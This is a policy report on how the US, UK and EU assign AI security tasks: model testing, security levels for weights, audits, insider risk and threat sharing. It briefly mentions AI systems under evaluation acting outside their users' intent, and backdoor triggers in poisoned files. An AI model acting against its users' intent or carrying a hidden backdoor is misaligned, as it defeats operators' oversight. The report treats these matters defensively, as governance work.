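CAISI has most of what a technical institute needs to support a lead agency, including testing experience. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or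 removed, so that testers can see what a model could do without them. CAISI also chairs TRAINS, a taskforce through which specialists from other agencies join the tests. TRAINS began in 2024 with members from defence, energy, homeland security and health, and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

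However, CAISSI lacks a secure legal basis, a large budget and stable leadership. At last report, no law had made it permanent, and the Commerce Secretary changed its name and mission by his own decision in June 2025. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year. Assuming a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 33 people and no computing. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

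CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press then reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

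Supporters think this could bring CAISSI more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Congress began asking in August why CAISSI had stopped publishing them.

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center opened in 2023 as the AI Security Center and was renamed after Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes its field as protecting SI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and includes training data, models and protection against theft. This is the US mandate closest to securing the models themselves. But the centre's stated purpose covers only national security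 systems and the defence industry, which leaves out most hospitals and banks.

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. CAISSI's record suggests it may not be the only one, but the NSA has far more people and its own intelligence on foreign attackers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov.

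The NSA has conflicting uses for that access. It wants to test the models, use them in its own work and, as a spy agency, perhaps exploit their flaws against foreign users. It might therefore prefer to keep a flaw secret, whereas an agency concerned only with defense would report it at once. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, used a leaked NSA hacking tool, and the agency had reportedly used the underlying Windows flaw for years before telling Microsoft. This history might make a developer hesitate to give the NSA a model without its safeguards.

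Treasury already coordinates security for the financial sector, so it has good contacts with banks, but it has little obvious expertise in AI models. Commerce houses CAISI and NIST, and its control over sensitive exports could help after a theft, but part of its job is to help US companies sell their products.

| Need | CISA | Commerce, with CAISSI | NSA centre | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over developers | Can recommend, not order | Export controls, but no general power to order a fix | None published | Sanctions and financial rules |
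| AI testing staff | Not its speciality | Experienced but few | Probably the most | Not its speciality |
| Unreleased models | Through the voluntary scheme | Agreements with five developers | Through the voluntary scheme, and wants more | Through the voluntary scheme |
| Intelligence | From other agencies | From other agencies | Its own | Some of its own, mainly financial |
| Developers' trust | Little record with AI | Longest record of testing | Complicated by spying | Little record with AI |
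| Independence | Weak | Weak and under strain | Weak, and hard to check | Weak |
| Reach | Widest | Many companies, but no emergency role | Defence | Finance |

Judging by the table, CISA should probably lead, with CAISSI as its technical institute and the NSA supplying both with intelligence and classified tests. CISA would need its staffing restored before it could take on this role. No candidate does well on independence, because all of them answer to the president. Congress could make CAISSI more independent by giving it a permanent legal basis, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to publish its results, except for details that would help an attacker.

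### The contest between departments

Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would set off a bureaucratic turf war. There are already signs of one. Three agencies share responsibility for the voluntary scheme, and the White House cited friction with Commerce as a reason to take over CAISSI's leadership. Parts of the administration have also disagreed about Anthropic. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relays an Axios report that the NSA was using the model in April while the Pentagon, its parent department, was trying to block the company as a supplier.

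The agencies can cooperate when they want to. On 20 October 2026, the NSA centre, CAISSI, CISA and others jointly issued ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI system under evaluation acts outside its user's intent (NSA, 2026). But joint advice is easy to agree on because no agency gives up authority by signing it. A better test of cooperation would be a model flaw that CAISSI wants to publish and the NSA wants to keep secret. The public documents don't name anyone to settle such a dispute.

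### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The force's report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

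The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, which end on 1 February 2027 if counted from its creation. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, which would give it until 12 February. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed in September, and Michael will build a system for developers to report incidents.

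The Force has some advantages over a lone adviser. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Kupor could help with the shortage of technical staff. But all four leaders have other demanding jobs, and none comes from CISA, Commerce or Treasury, so the leadership does not include anyone from the body that would have to call the hospitals.

The Force's powers are also unclear. In MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the role would have, or whether it would include setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. The Force would be a poor substitute for a permanent lead agency, but it can settle disputes while the president backs it, and its report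 is an obvious place to recommend such an agency.

### Britain and the EU

Britain already has a similar pair of organisations. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations and helps them during serious attacks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, so it can draw on secret intelligence while dealing openly with hospitals and companies. The government created it in 2016 partly to replace several overlapping bodies with one public point of contact.

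The institute is also much better funded than its US counterpart, CAISI, which gets about an eighth as much according to the Associated Press. That implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year for the British institute. There is some evidence that the pairing works. Britain's intelligence services got access to Anthropic's Mythos through the institute, according to The Decoder, so a developer that trusted the testers did not need a separate arrangement with those services.

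Neither British body can order a developer to fix a model. The institute relies on companies, mostly based in another country, to give it access voluntarily, and it has no law of its own to protect it from a minister who dislikes its findings.

The EU has the legal power that Britain and the United States lack. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

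Other bodies do the rest of the job. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives advice, helps develop certification schemes and supports cooperation among national response teams. National authorities supervise critical operators and most products built on AI. If a model flaw affected a hospital in Lyon, the AI Office would deal with the model's developer, French authorities would deal with the hospital, and ENISA would help inform other countries. None of these bodies is an intelligence service, and member states decide what secrets to share with Brussels. The AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025, and many worked on subjects other than model safety.

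### Promoting an industry and policing it

All three systems place model testing or supervision in a department that also wants the AI industry to grow. These goals conflict most clearly at CAISI. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary told it to look for security risks in models and also to guard US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). If its testers found a serious flaw in a leading American model, publishing the finding might give those governments a reason to regulate.

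Nuclear power offers a well-documented precedent. A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian reactors and regulating their safety. Critics came to think that the commission put encouragement ahead of safety. At public hearings starting in 1972, experts from its own laboratories questioned its rules for the emergency cooling of reactors. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor development to a different agency.

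Separating regulation from promotion did not fully solve the problem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator, which had inherited staff and habits along with its duties.

The comparison isn't exact, because the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a licence and CAISSI can't refuse anything. Promoting AI and securing it also sometimes require the same thing, since a department that promotes American AI has good reason to stop a rival from stealing the weights. The two aims conflict when a finding would delay a release or frighten customers, so decisions about publishing flaws and warning operators need the most protection from the people promoting AI. In any of these systems, it is a warning sign if results stop appearing without a stated reason.

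### Who holds each task

| Task | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Gaps and duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | CAISSI; the NSA for classified hacking tests | AI Security Institute | Developers, with evaluation by the AI Office | US duplicate: two testers with no published rule for disagreements. US gap: the voluntary scheme leaves out open-weight models |
| Warn operators | CISA, the NSA and CAISSI; Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws | NCSC | National response teams, with ENISA | US duplicate: several sources of warnings. Gap in all three: no complete list of who uses each model |
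| Set standards | NIST and CAISSI, voluntary; the NSA for national security systems | The technology department and NCSC, voluntary | AI Office for models; European standards bodies for products; ENISA on certification | Possible duplicate in the EU where models and products meet |
| Compel developers | Nobody has a general power over model security; the FTC can act on unfair or deceptive practices | Nobody has a general power over model security | The Commission, through the AI Office | Gap in the US and UK |
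| Respond to attacks | CISA for most operators; the NSA for national security systems; the FBI investigates | NCSC, with the police | National response teams, with ENISA; AI Office for the developer | US gap: no named lead for an attack on a developer. EU gap: no single body handles both model and operators |

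## Setting security standards for private developers and checking them

A lead agency can advise a developer to improve its security, but a profit-seeking developer may sensibly refuse, because other people would bear most of the loss from a failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security control costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious compromise by one percentage point. A compromise would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone together, including the developer, $20 billion. The yearly value of the control is the cut in probability multiplied by the loss:

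- for the developer, 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million;
- for society, 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million.

The developer would lose $40 million a year by installing the control, but society would gain $150 million. The same conflict arises over any equally effective control that costs between $10 million and $200 million.

In practice, nobody knows very precisely how much the control reduces the risk. Society breaks even if the control cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, so an official could overestimate its effect fourfold and still be right to require it. The developer breaks even only if the cut is five percentage points. Gekker and colleagues expect this gap to widen at the highest levels of security, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last while the benefits spread across society.

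### RAND's five security levels

Most current standards for protecting weights draw on RAND's 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who identified the 38 routes to theft mentioned earlier. They also estimated which kinds of attacker could use each route, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. Gekker and colleagues, several of whom worked on the levels, have since estimated how long it would take to reach the top three.

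| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Estimated time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs | Not estimated |
| SL-2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Not estimated |
| SL-3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About 1 year |
| SL-4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 2–3 years |
| SL-5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least 5 years, with government help |

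According to SecurityWeek, the report mainly recommends limiting and controlling access to the weights and hardening systems against anyone copying them out. Because each level is defined by the attacker it should stop, a government can require SL-3 without naming particular products. But the levels measure only protection against theft, and a developer at SL-4 could still train on poisoned data or ship a bad update automatically, as Amazon did. A standard for shared models therefore also needs rules on training data and releases.

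### What developers have adopted and what outsiders can confirm

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework matched its security recommendations to RAND's levels. A RAND task force that includes developers and government experts is working out the detailed requirements for SL-5. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and covers AI systems more broadly. The government intended it as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

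The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' own risk frameworks with the EU's security measures. Such a comparison can show what each company has promised, but not whether any of them has installed the controls. Gekker and colleagues think organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to check.

Public evidence does not firmly establish any developer's security level. A later RAND report, which applies the method to secret training techniques and identifies 44 ways to steal them, says only that most leading developers "might already" follow the practices behind the lower levels. The one-year estimate for SL-3 also implies that developers generally had not reached it in early 2026. Until an auditor shows otherwise, an official might reasonably assume that a developer is at SL-2 and that a competent criminal gang could therefore break in.

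### Five ways to change a developer's decision

The table uses the same invented control, for which the developer is $40 million a year short.

| Lever | What would make the control worth buying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | A $160 million fine, if inspectors would catch a missing control one year in four | Needs inspectors who can tell whether a control works |
| Procurement terms | Government contracts that bring in over $40 million a year in profit and require the control | No hold on a developer that can do without the government |
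| Voluntary pledge | Over $40 million a year in lost trade or reputation if the company breaks its word | Outsiders may never learn that it did |
| Liability | Making the developer pay at least $5 billion of the $20 billion loss | Victims may not notice a theft or be able to prove its cause, and the developer may not have $5 billion |
| Help in return for compliance | A subsidy, or secure facilities, worth at least $40 million a year | Taxpayers may fund controls that the company would have bought anyway |

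A legal minimum around SL-3 looks reasonable for models on either of the two lists described earlier, since Gekker and colleagues think companies can pay for that level, and even SL-4, themselves. But SL-5 calls for sites cut off from outside networks and for counterintelligence against foreign spies, which a company can't provide alone. A government could offer both on condition that the developer accepts regular audits.

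Procurement contracts are the quickest way to set security standards where the government is already a large customer. Gekker and colleagues point to a proposal for the 2026 US defence authorisation act that would have set rules on insiders and suppliers for companies selling AI to the Pentagon. But if the contract terms cover only the government's own copy of a model, hospitals that depend on the same model get no benefit.

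### The EU code

The AI Act requires adequate protection for models with systemic risk, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can provide it. A developer that signs the code first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer then adopts the measures in an appendix, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the measures include insider-threat training, outside security reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for reporting bugs.

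Before selling the model in the EU, the developer gives the AI Office a report on its security goal and measures, including how closely the measures match guidance such as RAND's. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

This arrangement depends heavily on the AI Office's willingness to confront developers. A developer that sets itself a modest security goal can meet it in full, so officials have to challenge its choice of which attackers to defend against, as well as check its controls.

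The code also exempts developers from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This could leave shared models open to tampering, because an attacker might target a cheap, unremarkable model that 600 critical operators use. The exemption makes more sense for theft, since a thief could download a better model for free. The commitment also ends once the developer publishes the weights, but operators would still need a way to confirm that their copy is genuine, such as a digital signature on the files.

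The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests it may shape what people expect of developers worldwide. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A natural first step would be to request information, most usefully the Security Goal, the latest outside review and a list of unfixed problems.

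### The White House Accord and the states

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new legal requirements. Each company promises four layers of control:

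1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The board committee is useful because a security chief whose budget request fails can take an auditor's finding to someone senior. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet to set standards and best practices, so for now they will be tested against standards they wrote themselves.

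The Accord is also mainly about how models behave. The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for companies to watch for dangerous capabilities and stop their models from hacking other systems, but it doesn't mention theft of model weights. An auditor could approve every control on that list without visiting the machines that store the weights. Microsoft and Amazon, which both run other developers' models in their clouds, also did not sign.

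The unpublished US scheme for reviewing models before release seems to include some protection for weights. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that the scheme limits access by the developer's own employees. However, the review lasts at most 30 days, and the weights are still worth stealing after it ends.

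Some states have gone further on audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which gives auditors time to train but leaves 2027 uncovered. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Two other California bills, in their 2025 forms, dealt with who checks developers. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This protection would have rewarded good security, but it would also have made a certificate from a lenient body very valuable. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

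### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims SL-3 protection for a hosted model that 300 hospitals use. The auditor and developer first agree on the scope. Checking only the main weight store would miss the copies that engineers use for experiments, the copy that a cloud company runs, and the system that sends out updates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends auditing the whole organisation, including unreleased models that it uses internally. Many of the paper's authors work for bodies that evaluate or insure AI and might benefit from more audits, but the advice fits the ways that weights would be stolen.

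The auditor then gathers evidence, such as a list of everyone who can read the weights, a sample of the access logs and the records of who approved each exception. The auditor also interviews engineers, who often know about shortcuts that no document mentions. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, told MeriTalk that auditors also need records of training data, changes to the model and its behavior after deployment. He warned that an attacker who alters the logs can destroy the audit trail. Everpure has a commercial interest in this advice, but an auditor would still be wise to compare the logs with a copy that the system's administrators can't edit. If some records are too sensitive to leave the building, a few members of the audit team can read them on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

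Testers could then put a harmless file as large as the model's weights where the weights are stored and try to copy it out, first from outside and then with an ordinary employee's login. They would record how far they got and how long the defenders took to notice. Gekker and colleagues recommend that testers and defenders review the results together afterward. They also want government teams to run some of the attacks, because those teams know from intelligence how foreign spies operate.

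If the testers get the file out, they should tell the head of security that day. The full findings go later to executives, the board and, where the law provides for it, the regulator. The findings stay confidential because attackers could use any holes that haven't been fixed.

The developer gets a short period, perhaps ten working days, to point out factual errors in the audit. The auditor decides which corrections to accept and records any dispute, so the developer can't negotiate the conclusion. The developer then fixes the problems by agreed dates, and the auditor repeats the failed tests.

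Finally, the auditor publishes a summary with the scope, the dates, the level tested, the access the developer allowed and the number of serious problems still open. Foreign governments may also want to rely on the summary. Brundage and colleagues argue that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, if the developer moves the model to another cloud company in March, the hospitals can no longer rely much on January's approval of the old arrangement.

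They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves and are separate from RAND's levels of security. They consider the first level the best of current practice and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible, so audits currently detect carelessness much more reliably than dishonesty.

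### Who pays, and how paper compliance shows

If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties publicly, using standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting work that financial auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and set up a board to oversee the auditors.

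Changing who pays auditors can also help. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than those the factories had hired, and the factories they audited then polluted less. For shared models, the lead agency could similarly charge each developer a fee and choose its auditor from an accredited list. There may be very few qualified auditors at first, so the agency might have to reuse them, and it should have its own testers check some of their work.

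The US nuclear regulator goes further and keeps at least two inspectors full-time at every reactor site. That would be excessive for most developers, but it might suit the few whose weights a foreign state would most like to steal.

A company that complies only on paper usually has excellent documents but weak audits. The auditor reads the policy for removing old accounts but never tries to log in with one. The developer picks the test dates and excludes its busiest systems. The same serious finding returns each year with a new deadline, or the auditor never finds anything. An agency can check by having a second team repeat part of an audit without seeing the first result. It can also compare scores with incidents over several years, and if developers with good scores don't have fewer incidents, the audit is measuring the wrong things.

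### Insiders

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, the complaint alleges that a colleague found a recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room around 30 September, about two days after someone put it there. The engineer, who had worked at OpenAI for about a year, allegedly wasn't authorised to use the room and went in on 5 October to retrieve the device. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. No court has yet tested the allegations.

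If the complaint's allegations are true, encrypting the weights would have made no difference. Frudd reports in the Epoch Times that the complaint describes meetings in the room about dealings with government and strategic decisions. A spy could learn from such meetings where the weights are, who can reach them and which defences the company has postponed. Locks that record who enters, regular searches for devices, and staff who report odd objects are fairly ordinary protections against this.

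Gekker and colleagues cite stronger evidence, the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They also describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in the United States.

Commercial background checks normally cover little beyond criminal records and past jobs. Government clearance investigations also look at debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and may include a polygraph. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to some AI researchers or using only the relevant parts, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence. The second option seems better for most staff, because full clearances are slow and intrusive and could exclude many foreign researchers who have done nothing wrong. Either way, the developer needs to repeat the checks, since someone trustworthy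 when hired may later run into debt or come under pressure.

Reducing access is probably more effective than trying to predict who will betray the company. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one does it is about 9.5%. With 50, it is about 0.5%. Requiring two people to approve every copy would lower it further. These restrictions would slow research, and if too few people have access, an urgent repair may have to wait until one of them is available.

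### Do fixed standards age quickly and favour large firms?

Legislators could put the security target in law and let the lead agency revise the detailed measures every year, or within days in an emergency. The measures would need revising because RAND's security levels depend on what attackers can do. A developer could drop from SL-3 to SL-2 without changing anything if criminals got better tools. A list of approved products would go out of date even faster. Developers could use alternatives to the agency's measures that work equally well, as the EU code already allows.

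However, flexible standards are harder to audit, and a company with many lawyers will be better at arguing that its alternative is good enough. So some rules should stay fixed. For example, a rule that no one acting alone may copy the full weights will probably still make sense in ten years.

Security controls can burden small developers more than large ones. A $50 million control costs about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $40 billion in revenue, but 25% for one with $200 million. The EU code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports, which reduces their paperwork but not the cost of the controls. Exempting them from security requirements would be a mistake if hospitals depend on their models, because thieves and saboteurs may target a model whatever its developer's revenue. It would be better to subsidise the controls or have several small developers share a secure data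 centre. The shared centre would need especially strong protection, since one break-in could expose all of their models.

Secret rules make the problem worse. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the unpublished US scheme will push customers towards "government-approved" closed models, and that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. A government can keep its attack methods and test questions classified while publishing which developers the rules cover, what they must achieve and how a small company can apply.

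## Setting up information sharing between developers, users and government

An auditor can find a developer's weaknesses but won't usually know about a recent attack on a rival. In many industries, companies warn each other about threats and weaknesses through a membership body called an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries to form these centres, and banks, hospitals and water companies now have them.

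### How an ISAC handles a report

To join an information-sharing centre, an organisation shows that it belongs to the sector, signs a confidentiality agreement and usually pays a yearly fee that rises with its size. The fees pay for analysts, a secure website and someone on call at night. Some centres offer small organisations a cheap or free membership with fewer services.

Suppose a developer's security staff notice that someone has used a contractor's login to look for the computers that hold the model weights. They send the ISAC the times of the activity and the network addresses and software the intruder used. An analyst removes the developer's name and checks whether other members have reported the same addresses. If two of them have, one group is probably targeting several members, and the analyst writes an alert explaining what to look for and what to block. Members search their own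 records and report any matches.

Each alert carries a label that limits who may see it. Many centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, which has five.

| Label | Who may see the alert |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
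| Clear | Anyone |

The choice between the two amber labels matters a lot for shared models. The vendor behind a hospital's AI assistant can share an Amber alert with the hospital, but it must keep an Amber+Strict alert within its own organisation. A cautious analyst who picks the stricter label may therefore prevent the warning from reaching the hospital whose patients are at risk.

Anonymity is harder to provide for AI developers than for banks. In an information-sharing centre with 500 banks, removing the sender's name from a report usually hides which bank sent it. If only five companies train the most capable models, their rivals can often guess which one sent a report. An analyst could wait for several reports and combine them, but this would delay the information. In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues put speed ahead of completeness because developers change their models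 so quickly that a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months.

### What to share about models

| What a member notices | What it should send | Who can use it | What should stay restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt to steal weights | The intruder's methods and network addresses, and how staff noticed | Other developers and cloud companies | Where the weights are, and any holes that are still open |
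| Accounts used for distillation | Patterns in payments, timing and types of query | Other developers | Ordinary customers' names and prompts; prices and sales figures |
| A poisoned file or plug-in | Its name, version and digital fingerprint | Anyone who may have installed it | The input that triggers a backdoor, until operators have removed it |
| A rise in one kind of attack | Counts, targets and a general description | All operators | The exact wording of attacks that still work |

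The fingerprint of a poisoned file is the easiest of these to share, because it reveals almost nothing about the sender and any operator can check for it in minutes. Details of an attempted theft are the hardest to share, because a useful description of how an intruder got close to the weights may also reveal the developer's defences to its competitors.

Gekker and colleagues want members to agree in advance on the scope of sharing, partly to keep security cooperation separate from product and commercial matters. They also point out that the sharing system is itself a valuable target. An intruder who read the centre's files would learn which attacks the members had noticed and, by elimination, which they hadn't.

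### Why members keep quiet

A hypothetical centre has ten members, each with one piece of useful news. Reporting it leaves the sender 2 units worse off and each of the other nine members 1 unit better off. If *k* other members report, a member ends up with *k* − 2 units by reporting and *k* units by staying silent.

Each participant is therefore 2 units better off staying silent, whatever the others do, but if everyone reasons this way, everyone gets zero. If all ten report, each receives 9 units and gives up 2, for a net gain of 7. Economists call this a public goods problem.

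Suppose the 2 units a member loses by reporting consist of 1 unit of legal risk, half a unit of possible embarrassment and half a unit of staff time. Legal protection removes the legal risk, and anonymity removes the possible embarrassment. Reciprocity instead lets members that report see everything, while silent members get only a basic alert worth 0.4 units per report.

| Arrangement | Cost of a report | Each member's gain if all ten report | Gain from silence if the other nine report | Others who must report before it pays to join them |
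|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2 | 7 | 9 | It never pays |
| Legal protection | 1 | 8 | 9 | It never pays |
| Legal protection and anonymity | 0.5 | 8.5 | 9 | It never pays |
| Reciprocity alone | 2 | 7 | 3.6 | 4 |
| All three | 0.5 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1 |

Legal protection and anonymity make reporting less risky, but a purely selfish member would still stay silent. Only reciprocity would persuade such a member to report, and even then nobody would want to go first. A centre that relied on reciprocity alone would need about five members to commit together at the start, but one that also offered legal protection and anonymity would need two.

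A good analyst could remove even that obstacle. If an analyst at the centre replies within the hour that two other companies have seen the same intruder and explains how they got rid of him, the sender benefits from its own report. Once that help is worth more than the remaining half unit, reporting is worthwhile even for a member acting alone. A new centre should probably hire its analysts before it spends much time on its membership rules.

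The example leaves out two important facts about AI developers. They compete, so a developer may lose more than 2 units by sending a report that helps a rival. But they also deal with each other repeatedly, and in a small group a company that never contributes soon gets a reputation for it.

If members must share information to receive it, a clinic with no security staff would lose access to warnings because it has nothing to report, leaving its patients exposed. Members may also send worthless reports to keep their access. The centre can address both problems by giving everyone the basic warning, reserving the technical detail for contributors, and having analysts count only the reports that proved useful.

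Evidence on who contributes in practice is sparse, because ISACs rarely publish it. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by IT-ISAC, the US centre for information technology companies, describes frequent exchanges about AI in its technical committee and special interest groups, but not how many members supply the material. Better figures are available for a related government service, CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, and they suggest that a busy service can depend on a single member. In 2024 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators passing through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

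### The 2015 Act

In the United States, the legal protection comes mainly from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Lawyers often call it CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency called CISA. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act protects companies that share threat information from antitrust liability and some other lawsuits. It also exempts what they share from freedom of information laws, preserves their trade secrets and legal privilege, and lets federal agencies use the information only for cybersecurity. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that the Act overrides conflicting state law, so companies don't have to check each state's law before sending a warning.

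The Act fits some threats to models better than others. Its terms "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" easily cover an intruder's network addresses or the fingerprint of a poisoned file. But its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Someone who distills a model by sending far too many queries through ordinary paid accounts may be doing little more than breaking those terms, so a careful lawyer might advise a developer not to rely on the Act when describing the accounts to a rival. Congress could remove the doubt by naming distillation and model flaws in the definition.

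Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, was restored on 12 November, lapsed again at the end of January 2026, and was restored retroactively on 3 February. In September Congress extended it again, to 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a longer renewal. Paul chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and has free speech concerns.

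Congress is considering a longer renewal. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share threat indicators in real time. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that on 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step towards a government funding package that might also include the defence bill. Negotiators had not finished the text, so with about a week left it was unclear whether the Act would be extended for ten years, for a few weeks or not at all.

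In a July letter quoted by Federal News Network, several industry associations warned that a lapse in the threat data sharing law would fundamentally endanger Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order called for. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the autumn 2025 lapse appears to have had only a limited effect on sharing.

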